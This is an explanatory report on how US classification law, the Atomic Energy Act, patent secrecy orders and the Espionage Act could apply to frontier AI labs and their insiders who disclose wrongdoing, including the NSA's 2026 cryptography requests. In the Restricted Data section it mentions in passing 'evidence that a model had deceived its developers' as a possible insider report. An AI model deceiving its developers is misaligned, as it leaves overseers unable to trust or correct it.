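# Classified Frontier AI Work and the Legal Exposure of Insiders Who Disclose

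## What does it mean to classify AI work, and who would be affected?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. In the United States, a few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of that work. They guard it much as other firms guard trade secrets, with employment agreements, access controls and the threat of a lawsuit. Classified information is information that an authorized US official has marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret under a presidential order. A person who reveals it without permission risks prison under the Espionage Act of 1917, among other laws. If the government classified frontier AI work, people who now mostly risk their jobs by disclosing it would also risk prison, including anyone who wanted to report wrongdoing.

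As of late 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, has asked leading labs to pause AI research on cryptography and is considering requiring people in the industry to hold government clearances for such work, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA also examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

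### Levels of classification

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, sets the rules for classifying national security information. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that supervises the system, publishes the text as *Classified National Security Information* (2009). In August 2026, ISOO's director still treated the order as the governing text in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

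An official marks information Confidential if a leak could reasonably cause damage to national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. At every level, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who has significant doubt that information needs classifying must leave it unclassified.

Expected damage is one of four conditions. Two others are that someone with classification authority makes the decision and that the subject falls within one of eight categories. The categories include cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, so a good deal of frontier AI research would fit. The fourth condition is harder to meet. The government must own or control the information, or the information must have been produced by or for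 the government. A model that a company trained with its own money on its own computers does not obviously meet this condition, and whether officials can classify it depends on the legal route they take.

Under the order, information covers documents and any knowledge that a person can communicate. For an AI lab, that could include model weights (the numbers learned in training, which let whoever holds them run the model), a training recipe, the result of a safety test, or what a researcher remembers of a meeting. Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something the separate facts do not. Information stays classified even after someone leaks it, so an insider who confirms a newspaper story may be making a new disclosure. Classification normally lasts ten years unless an official can set an earlier end date, but it can last up to 25 years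 if the official judges the information sensitive enough.

### Clearances, need-to-know and compartments

Before a person may see classified information, an agency must grant them a security clearance, which is a finding that they are eligible for access. This follows a background investigation, with one tier for access up to Secret and another for Top Secret. The person must also sign a secrecy agreement and have a need-to-know, which means someone authorized to decide has judged that they require this particular information for their work.

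Outsiders tend to overlook that access to classified information requires a need to know it as well as a clearance. An engineer whose clearance lets her train a model for an agency has no right to learn what the agency then does with it, and she may not be free to discuss her work with a colleague who holds the same clearance.

Some classified information has further access restrictions, usually called compartments. Sensitive compartmented information comes from intelligence sources, methods or analysis, and the director of national intelligence sets up the formal systems that control it. A special access program adds protections beyond those normal for the same classification level. Ordinarily, only the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of defense, state, homeland security and energy, and their principal deputies can create one. Unless a statute requires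 the program, they must find both that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules would not protect it. Such programs are supposed to stay small. For the most sensitive, an agency head can restrict the Information Security Oversight Office's access to its director alone. If a frontier AI project became a special access program, an insider with a complaint about it could lawfully describe the problem to very few people.

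### How a private company comes to hold secrets

The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), a regulation in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), contains the rules for companies. A company comes under them mainly through a classified contract, which is any contract, license, agreement or grant that requires access to classified information to perform, even if the contract document itself is not classified. The rules also cover bidding and negotiation, so a lab can take on secrecy duties before it wins any work.

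A company cannot apply for a clearance for itself. Under the manual's section on companies, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the access must serve a legitimate government need. The company must exist under US law, and foreign owners must not have so much influence over it that clearing it would be against the national interest. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who runs its insider-threat program all need clearances. Other executives and directors may not need them, because the government can agree to exclude particular people from classified information. Those people then help run a company while they may not know about part of its work.

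Only government officials can make the original decision to classify information. Company employees still produce classified documents, because anyone who summarizes or restates classified material must carry its marking over to the new text. A contractor's researcher may also find something that nobody has classified yet but that seems to need it, such as a model's unexpected ability to break a cipher. She then has to protect the finding and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

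### Who the insiders are

An insider is anyone with authorized access to non-public frontier AI work. The eCFR manual limits the term to cleared contractor personnel, which excludes most of the people who now know how frontier models work and where they go wrong.

Company staff are the largest group affected. In a lab with a few classified contracts, a minority of staff would hold clearances and could not tell the rest what they had learned. Contractors and consultants would also be affected. For security purposes, a consultant counts as an employee of the firm that hired them, but may see classified material only on that firm's premises or on an authorized visit.

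Outside evaluators, who test models before release, may work for a private organization or the government. More people may well gain early access. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with an advanced model before its release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An engineer at a power company could then be an insider with access to an unreleased model. Cleared officials, such as the NSA staff who review unreleased models, may know what the government does with a model once it has one, which company staff often do not.

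Foreign nationals are in the most awkward position because they do not qualify for a security clearance. According to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the most they can receive is a limited access authorization, which goes no higher than Secret and ends with the approved project. It does not cover intelligence information or Restricted Data, which is information about nuclear weapons and related subjects that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret from its creation, whoever produces it.

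US AI companies employ many foreign experts, and under the NSA's proposed rules the companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for Americans, according to the Reuters story in Geo News. One of its sources said that officials could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and bar them from access to it. These researchers would still know what they had learned, but might be unsure whom they could lawfully consult about it.

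### Inside reports, authorized recipients and the public

An insider who has found wrongdoing can report it inside the organization, to a manager, a safety team or the board. They can take it to an authorized recipient, a person or office legally allowed to receive the secret, such as a cleared inspector general (an official who investigates waste, abuse and lawbreaking inside an agency). Or they can make a public disclosure by giving the information to the press or publishing it.

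Telling a manager is usually the least risky way to raise a concern about unclassified work, but if the work is classified, it can be an unauthorized disclosure. ISOO's text of the order defines an unauthorized disclosure as a communication or transfer of classified information to an unauthorized recipient, with no exception for colleagues. A researcher who takes a classified concern to an uncleared safety lead, or to a director whom the government has excluded from access, has made an unauthorized disclosure even if the information never leaves the company.

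Many kinds of disclosure fall between a report to an inspector general and a leak to a newspaper. A provision of the U.S. Code on leak investigations in the intelligence agencies defines an unauthorized disclosure as one to any recipient, and a "public" one as a disclosure to a journalist or media organization. By those definitions, people who would never think of themselves as leakers can make an unauthorized disclosure, though not a public one, by sharing classified information with a spouse, an uncleared lawyer or an AI safety nonprofit.

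### A person's job and a person's liberty

A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. An employer that dismisses or demotes someone for making one has broken the law, and the employee can seek a remedy, though usually only after the harm has occurred. A whistleblower law that binds only employers does not give the employee immunity from prosecution, because immunity would have to bind prosecutors.

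Suppose a cleared engineer at a contractor learns that an agency is using a model to spy unlawfully on Americans. She reports it to a cleared inspector general, and the law forbids her employer to punish her for the report. But to back up her account, she has also copied classified logs onto her laptop and taken it home. If the company fires her because of the report, she can complain of retaliation. Under the intelligence agencies' rules, as described in Perry's Congressional Research Service paper on intelligence whistleblowers, a review panel that agrees with her can recommend that the agency head take remedial action. That process does not prevent the Justice Department from charging her for copying the logs and taking them home.

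Perry also notes that these rules treat retaliation against a person's employment separately from retaliation against their security clearance. The distinction matters because an engineer who loses her clearance cannot do a classified job even if her employer has not fired her.

Someone who gives classified information to the press generally has neither job protection nor protection from prosecution. Federal employees keep their job protection for a leak only if it involves no classified information and is not otherwise a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Law and Leaks to the Press*. The same office's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* describes prosecutions of people who claimed an altruistic motive. Some of those cases failed, but no defendant was acquitted because the public interest in the information was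 great enough. PEN America's *Secret Sources* (2015) argued that weak protection for intelligence whistleblowers, combined with the Obama administration's readiness to prosecute leakers, had damaged press freedom. PEN is an advocacy group for writers and its evidence is from that period, but its argument depends on the same separation between employment law and criminal law.

### Three ways to organize secret AI work

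What an insider may say, and to whom, depends a good deal on who owns the work and who employs the people doing it.

A private lab may hold some classified contracts while most of its research stays commercial. The company owns its models and employs its staff, and classified and ordinary work take place within the same organization. An employee has to know whether a fact is classified before raising it with anyone. Government contracts can also restrict a company's dealings with Congress. Wakeman (2026) reported in *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress* that a November 2026 order requires contractors to report congressional requests and withhold what the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts.

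The government may instead own the project and pay a company or university to run and staff it, as it does at the nuclear weapons laboratories. Such a project does all its work for the government, so its results meet the ownership condition that keeps much private research from being classified. Officials could then classify any result that met the other tests. The staff remain employees of the contractor, so whistleblower rules written for federal employees do not automatically cover them.

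The government may also take over a lab outright, acquiring its weights and computers and directing its research. The company's trade secrets would become government information. Staff might become federal employees or remain employees of a company now wholly owned by the government, and their protections against retaliation would depend on which.

Real arrangements may not fit neatly into these categories. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian, whom Reuters quoted in the Geo News story, criticized the NSA's proposals as "nationalising AI-enabled encryption research". "Nationalising" is a loose description, since the measures in that story would leave the labs in private hands. For a cryptographer at one of those labs, however, a clearance requirement could have many of the same effects as a takeover: a secrecy agreement with the government, a short list of people she may talk to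 about her work, and possible prosecution if she talks to anyone else.

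## By what legal routes could frontier AI work become secret?

No general US statute lets officials declare a private company's research secret. Private work can become secret by several routes, which differ in who decides, what test the information must meet and whether the company can refuse. For most frontier AI work, a company would first have to agree to a contract, review terms or something similar. Information about nuclear weapons is the main exception, because Congress made it secret by statute wherever it arises.

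### The ownership-or-control test

The ownership condition in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) is the main obstacle to classifying a lab's own research. The order's definition of "information" also includes this condition, so the order covers only knowledge that the government owns, controls or produced, or that someone produced for it.

Suppose a lab uses its own money and computers to discover a much cheaper way to train models. The method may matter a great deal to national security, but the government neither owns it nor commissioned it. If a defense agency had paid for the research, the lab would have produced the method for the government, and officials could classify it. If the agency only borrows the finished model and tests it, officials can classify the test results, but this places no new restriction on the lab's knowledge of its own method.

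The meaning of "control" is uncertain because the current order, issued by President Obama, does not define it. President Bill Clinton's 1995 order, which Obama's replaced, defined control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. Under that definition, a lab's private research could not be under government control, because no agency originated it. Without that definition, officials could argue that a lab gives them control when it signs an agreement letting them decide who may see certain results. Courts have not had to rule on that argument for AI research.

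Staff at a lab that already works for the government must also protect any finding that seems to need classifying while an agency decides whether to classify it. The agency must still apply the ownership test, but a commercial team may have to keep its result secret for up to a month before anyone decides whether the government has a claim to it.

The order also forbids officials to classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". A theoretical result about why neural networks generalize from their training data would probably be safe. A mathematical result that weakens a widely used cipher may be just as basic, but cryptology, the field that most concerns the NSA, is one of the categories of information the order lets officials classify, so an official could easily call the result clearly related to national security. Other clauses bar officials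 from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or to restrain competition, so a lab could not properly ask an agency to classify a rival's discovery.

Neither a company nor an employee can sue the government to enforce these limits, because the order expressly creates no enforceable rights. A president can also rewrite them without Congress. As Lauren Harper wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, classification rests almost entirely on executive orders, with nuclear weapons information the most notable exception. No president had replaced Obama's order by late 2026, and *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026), which gives guidance on using AI tools with classified material, relies on that order for its authority.

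### Classified contracts

Information from a classified contract meets the ownership test almost automatically, because the company produces it for the government. The agency that awards the contract decides what is secret, normally in a classification guide that lists the sensitive elements of a subject and the level and duration of secrecy for each. Company staff then apply the guide to their own work.

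Most classification is done by people applying existing decisions or guides. Harper reported that in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, they made 49 million classification decisions, while officials made 58,501 original ones. That is more than 800 applied decisions for every original one. If an AI researcher's results became Secret under a contract, a colleague with a guide would be more likely to have marked them than a government official.

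Contracts can also bring more of a company's technology under secrecy rules than its managers expect. If a lab trains a copy of a commercial model on classified reports, parts of those reports may be recoverable from the copy's weights, so an agency would have good grounds to treat the weights as classified. The original model would remain commercial. Officials find it harder to justify secrecy for a general improvement that the lab made with its own money and merely uses in the government's version.

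The main limit on this route is that the company must consent. If it declines the work, the industrial security rules give officials no authority over its staff. A company can also end the contract later, but the people who saw classified information under it must go on protecting that information.

### Restricted Data and the "born secret" rule

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information can become secret without any official deciding that it should. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has removed from the category. The definition applies whoever owns the data, so a physicist who works out a weapon design alone at home has created Restricted Data. This is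 why lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

*‘Born Classified’* (Goodale, 1979) explains that the government had to show only that a publisher's information fit the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data and that the publisher had the knowledge the Act specifies, such as reason to believe that someone would use the information to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or taken it from the government. Anyone with that knowledge who reveals Restricted Data can face criminal penalties, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

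Goodale was writing about the best-known test of the rule. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the account together from interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government sued, and Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication, first for a few weeks and then by a preliminary injunction, which lasts while a case continues. Warren explained his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979).

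Warren accepted that some of the material was public, but he found ideas in the article that were vital to the hydrogen bomb and that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognizing what mattered and asking the right questions, so a synthesis of public facts could itself be secret. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner.

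The magazine relied on the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren answered that the history was at least three years old, that the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment, and that no statute comparable to the Atomic Energy Act had applied. He added that wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war, which would be irreversible.

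Higher courts never reviewed this reasoning. The government gave up its case after other newspapers published the information, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) dismissed the appeal on October 1, and the magazine ran the article in November. The case shows that a judge may enforce the born-secret rule against people who never held a clearance, but the decision was one trial judge's preliminary ruling and does not bind other courts.

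In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Princeton University researchers Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson apply the case to AI. They argue that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the instructions from public sources. The paper also argues that model weights might be Restricted Data if anyone who obtained them could retrieve nuclear secrets. It therefore distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, from closed models, whose developers can filter the answers, and suggests that with an effective filter only the outputs might be secret.

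The required knowledge might be easy to prove. Zhang and Henderson point out that AI companies have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their models, and that Warren more or less assumed the magazine had that knowledge once he found the article dangerous. The government could use a company's warnings to argue that the company had reason to expect harm.

This argument goes beyond anything a court has decided about AI, and it relies heavily on a ruling that no appeals court reviewed. A model that repeats textbook physics also reveals much less than Warren thought Morland's article did. But if the argument is right, a safety tester who gets a model to produce a credible nuclear weapon design may hold Restricted Data before anyone in government knows of it, and may break the law by attaching the transcript to an ordinary bug report. Filters do not help much, because some company staff can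 run the model without them. The rule covers only nuclear information, so it would not apply to a training method, a cyberattack capability or evidence that a model had deceived its developers.

### Secrecy orders and the cryptography dispute

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. The patent office shows defense agencies applications that may bear on national security. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it repeatedly. An applicant who knowingly breaks one can lose the right to a patent and spend up to two years in prison. The invention's owner can claim compensation from the government.

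A patent secrecy order can cover a private invention without any ownership test, but the process begins with a patent application. The patent office therefore cannot act on a training recipe that a lab keeps as a trade secret. The standard order forbids the applicant to tell anyone who did not already know of the invention, including the applicant's own employees, without official consent. An engineer under such an order could not discuss a safety problem with the invention with a newly hired colleague without that consent.

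In 1978 the patent office, at the NSA's urging, imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. Davida and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. It also withdrew a secrecy order on a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners had designed. Neither invention came from government work, and academic cryptographers feared that the NSA meant to take control of their field.

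The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then sought an arrangement that academics would accept. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask an author to change or withhold a paper, but the author remained free to publish it. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The system ran on those terms through the 1980s.

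The patent office was still using the older power in January 1987, when it put a secrecy order on an identification method that three Israeli researchers, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, had already presented at conferences. The government withdrew the order within days, after cryptographers objected.

Nuclear physicists kept some research secret voluntarily before the US government required it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists, who had made faulty measurements, turned to scarce heavy water instead.

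In both cases the researchers could decide what to do with their own work, but an AI company employee can't. If a lab agrees to an agency's request to stop a line of research, its managers can order staff to stop and its employment agreements can keep them quiet, without the government imposing any restriction. Only the company can refuse the request, so an employee who thinks the lab was wrong to agree has much less freedom to act than Davida had.

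### A new statute, the Defense Production Act or state ownership

Congress could extend the nuclear approach to AI by making certain research secret regardless of who produced it. Mark and Scher consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable model. They expect courts to require a statute, because agencies need clear authority from Congress to make decisions of such economic and political weight.

They also think that such a law would raise First Amendment problems. A rule that stopped researchers from publishing would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Warren thought the hydrogen bomb met that standard. It is much less certain that a training method could, particularly if the harm depends on what a future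 model might do.

Mark and Scher think First Amendment protection depends on the kind of information. Training algorithms are text that people write, read and discuss, so they are probably protected, although perhaps less strongly in a company than in a university. Weights are probably unprotected because they are numbers that instruct a machine, and no human reads them as an argument. If they are right, Congress could restrict the release of weights more easily than it could stop a researcher from explaining what went wrong in training. Most of what an insider would want to report about wrongdoing falls in the better-protected group, though the insider may have signed away some of that protection in a secrecy agreement.

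For national defense, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of others, and direct the allocation of scarce materials and services. It also lets officials demand information from companies. President Joe Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order to require reports on very large AI training runs, but President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

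None of these powers directly makes a company's research secret, but a compulsory order under the act could require a lab to build something for a defense agency, and that work could then meet the ownership test. Such an order would weaken the protection companies have under ordinary contracts, which require their consent. The government would probably face a fight over whether the act can force a company to create a new kind of model or only to supply what it already sells. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

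State ownership would meet the ownership test most directly, and some proposals for a national AGI project would involve it. The government could buy a lab or its assets if the owners agreed, but it would probably need a statute to take them by force. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953.

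### The government's moves in 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models carry out cyberattacks and related tasks, and the NSA's director decides when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order obliges only agencies and has no clause requiring a company to submit a model, although Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies could not opt out of NSA oversight. The order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

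The order still creates secrets, because the government produces the benchmarks and assessments and can classify them even when the model belongs entirely to a company. If the NSA tells a lab that its model is dangerously good at breaking into networks, secrecy law might allow an employee to describe the model's abilities from the company's own tests but not to reveal the NSA's finding.

Outsiders would have trouble judging such a finding. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that the NSA both sets and applies the standard, with no outside check on either step and no public definition of a covered model. She proposed using federally funded research centers as independent assessors.

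The Commerce Department also runs a voluntary review process, and by early October it had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). In July, the law firm Paul, Weiss described a mixture of executive orders and Commerce Department export-control directives, with no overarching set of federal regulations, and noted that Anthropic's Mythos models were then off the public market. Export controls are enforceable law, whereas the June order's review framework depends on cooperation.

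In September 2026, Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an accord that he called "morally binding". The following month his Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials, adopted its charter and began 120 days of work, which would end in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its first formal meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. But its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, and the defense official Emil Michael took on building a reporting system. The accord and the warning put pressure on companies, but neither makes any information secret.

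Private talks about cryptography had been going on since summer. VandeHei's Axios article of December 6, which the user interstice (2026) copied to the forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

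VandeHei compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime and could not fully explain why the government kept it quiet. The legal basis for rejecting or withdrawing a model is also unclear. It cannot be the June order's section on frontier models, so the administration must be relying on another law, its position as a customer and regulator, or the companies' consent.

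The reported pauses also followed requests. Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October and Google's nearly stopped in November, according to the Reuters story in Geo News, which also said that OpenAI had paused. The Information first described OpenAI's restraint, The New York Times then revealed the NSA's request to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters disclosed the Google pause on December 6, according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). VandeHei was less certain than the Reuters sources that all the labs had complied.

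Reuters also reported that, besides clearances, the NSA wants a first look at any significant code-breaking result and limits on commercial users who probe ciphers for weaknesses. The agency had sent these proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Clearances are common for private staff on government work but are rarely used to restrict theoretical science.

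OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" on a podcast that Reuters quoted, and said the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results. Soghoian, who described the proposals as nationalization, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of the Reuters sources gave this view some support, saying that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Even if Soghoian is right that secrecy would fail, Altman could still be right that the government should decide.

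The proposals would need a legal basis to bind anyone. A clearance rule makes sense only if there is classified information to protect, and the labs' own mathematics does not obviously qualify. The companies could change that by signing agreements that let the NSA see results first and help decide who else may see them, because officials could then claim control over those results. Such an agreement would let the agency classify research that no statute now allows it to classify, even if the researchers who did the work had not agreed to it.

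## Which secrecy crimes could a lab employee commit by disclosing?

No US statute punishes every unauthorized disclosure of classified information. Prosecutors choose among several overlapping statutes, which differ in what they protect, whom they bind and what the defendant must have known. Some do not depend on classification, so a lab employee cannot judge her risk just by checking whether a document is marked classified.

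Cleared staff often learn of these statutes from a form. The form that Northrop Grumman, a defense contractor, uses for people giving up their classified access cites sections 641, 793, 794, 798, 952 and 1924 of Title 18, the federal criminal code. Section 952, on diplomatic codes, applies only to federal employees, so it matters little to a lab. Outside Title 18, the Atomic Energy Act protects Restricted Data, and section 783 of Title 50 covers classified information that reaches foreign agents.

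| Statute | What it protects | Whom it binds | Act and state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 793(d) | National defense information | Anyone who holds it lawfully | Willfully gives it to someone not entitled to it, or keeps it after an entitled official demands it | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 793(e) | National defense information | Anyone who holds it without authorization | Willfully gives it to someone not entitled to it, or keeps it and fails to hand it to an entitled official | 10 years |
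| 18 U.S.C. 793(f) | National defense information | Anyone entrusted with it | Through gross negligence lets it leave its proper place, or knows of its removal or loss and does not promptly report it | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 794(a) | National defense information | Anyone | Gives it to a foreign government or its citizens, with intent or reason to believe it will injure the US or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in limited cases |
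| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Classified information on codes, ciphers and communications intelligence | Anyone | Knowingly and willfully gives it to an unauthorized person, or publishes it | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 1924 | Documents or materials containing classified information | Federal officers, employees, contractors and consultants | Knowingly removes them, intending to keep them in an unauthorized place | 5 years |
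| 18 U.S.C. 641 | Government records and things of value, including property made under contract | Anyone | Steals or converts them, disposes of them without authority, or knowingly receives them for personal use or gain | 10 years, or 1 year if worth $1,000 or less |
| 42 U.S.C. 2274 | Restricted Data | Anyone | Discloses it with intent, or with reason to believe, that it will injure the US or help a foreign nation | Life with intent; 10 years with reason to believe |
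| 42 U.S.C. 2277 | Restricted Data | Current and former staff of agencies and their contractors | Knowingly gives it to someone they have reason to believe is unauthorized | $12,500 fine, no prison |
| 50 U.S.C. 783 | Classified information | Federal employees and staff of companies that the government mostly owns | Gives it to someone they have reason to believe is a foreign government's agent | 10 years |

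Section 793 also covers conspiracy. If two people agree to break it and either acts on the plan, both face the same penalty as for the completed crime. Two engineers who agree to send a classified report to a newspaper could be guilty once one of them copies it, even if they never send it.

### What counts as national defense information

Prosecutors of leakers rely most on 18 U.S.C. § 793 (*Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*), which protects information "relating to the national defense". The section does not define that phrase, so the definition comes from the courts.

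In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the Espionage Act covers more than the ships, forts and other places it lists. A civilian investigator for Naval Intelligence had sold a Soviet agent the contents of more than fifty reports, mostly about Japanese activity on the West Coast, such as officials' travel and the movements of fishing boats. The two men argued that the Act covered only the listed places, because a broader reading would let a jury convict someone over a harmless report on crop yields. The Court took national defense to mean the military and naval establishments and "the related activities of national preparedness", and left juries to decide whether particular information fit that definition.

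The Court answered the worry about crop yields by pointing out that the provisions in that case required intent or reason to believe that the information would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The Court said this meant bad faith. It added that when there was no need for secrecy, as with reports the military had published, nobody could reasonably intend to give a foreign government an advantage.

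Lower courts developed that last point into a rule that the information must be "closely held". The Congressional Research Service traces the rule to *United States v. Heine* (1945), in which a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry compiled from magazines, catalogs and other open sources.

Under *Gorin*, much of what a frontier lab knows could relate to national defense. That almost certainly includes a model's ability to break into military networks, but would not include its tendency to flatter users.

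The leading decision on leaks to the press is *United States v. Morison* (1988), from the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states. Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst, took three satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier from a colleague's desk, cut off the borders with their secrecy markings and mailed them to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, where he hoped to get a job. He argued that Congress had meant section 793 to apply only to spies. The court held that subsections (d) and (e) cover disclosure to anyone "not entitled to receive" the information, with no exception for the press, and that the classification rules determined who was entitled.

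The trial judge told Morison's jury that the government had to prove that disclosing the photographs was potentially damaging to the United States or potentially useful to an enemy, and that the government had held them closely. It did not have to prove that any damage had occurred. A Secret marking is strong but not conclusive evidence on both points.

### Willfulness and remembered information

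Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted willfully. The trial judge in *United States v. Morison* defined this as acting voluntarily and with specific intent to do something the law forbids. A defendant who hopes to help the country can still meet that definition, and in an earlier ruling in the case (D. Md. 1985), the court excluded evidence of Morison's patriotism as irrelevant.

Prosecutors often use paperwork to prove willfulness. Morison had signed an agreement that named section 793 and warned him that unauthorized disclosure could be a crime. A cleared lab employee would have signed something similar, but a colleague without a clearance might not know that the information was secret.

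Subsections (d) and (e) treat documents differently from other information. If the defendant passes on a document, photograph, plan or other listed object, willfulness is enough. If she passes on information in another form, prosecutors must also prove she had reason to believe it could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. An engineer who describes a classified test from memory therefore has a defense that she would lose by handing over the test report. She may also lose the defense if she writes down what she remembers and sends that, because "writing" and "note" are both on the list.

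Courts have disagreed about how much this extra requirement protects a defendant. In 2005 prosecutors charged Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, two lobbyists for the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, with conspiring to pass on defense information they learned from officials. In *United States v. Rosen* (2006), the trial judge ruled that when the information was spoken, the government must prove that the defendant had a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or help a foreign government. The government dropped the case in 2009.

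Later rulings have been less favorable to defendants. The Congressional Research Service cites rulings in the cases of Thomas Drake, a former NSA official, and John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, that "reason to believe" does not require intent to do harm. The judge in Kiriakou's case also thought the Fourth Circuit had cast doubt on the *Rosen* reading in an early appeal. She reasoned that someone trained in the classification system could largely be expected to recognize the danger from the classification itself. On that view, the extra requirement helps an uncleared engineer more than a cleared one. These rulings came from courts near the intelligence agencies and do not bind a judge in San Francisco, who might still follow *Rosen*.

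Model weights are hard to place in either category. The statute's list includes a "model", but Congress had physical models in mind in 1917. If a court treated a weights file as information rather than as a listed object, prosecutors would have to meet the extra requirement. They could probably do so for a model the government had called dangerous.

### An uncleared engineer who learns of a classified use

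If a cleared colleague tells an uncleared engineer over lunch that a military agency uses their lab's model to select targets, the colleague has probably broken section 793(d). The engineer has committed no crime by listening, because the section bans receiving only documents and objects, and only for a purpose connected with harming the United States or helping a foreign nation.

Section 793(e) applies to an employee who learns defense information from a colleague without being authorized to have it. If she willfully repeats it to a reporter, she faces the same ten-year maximum as her colleague. Repeating it to an uncleared manager could also be a crime, since the manager is not entitled to it either. Prosecutors would have to show that she knew enough about its secrecy and its potential for harm, which would be much easier if her colleague had warned her not to repeat it.

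The engineer is in more immediate danger if her colleague gives her a document. A person who holds defense documents lawfully commits the retention offense only by refusing an official's demand for them, but someone who holds them without authorization must hand them to an entitled official even if nobody asks. If the engineer willfully keeps the document as evidence, she may already be committing a crime.

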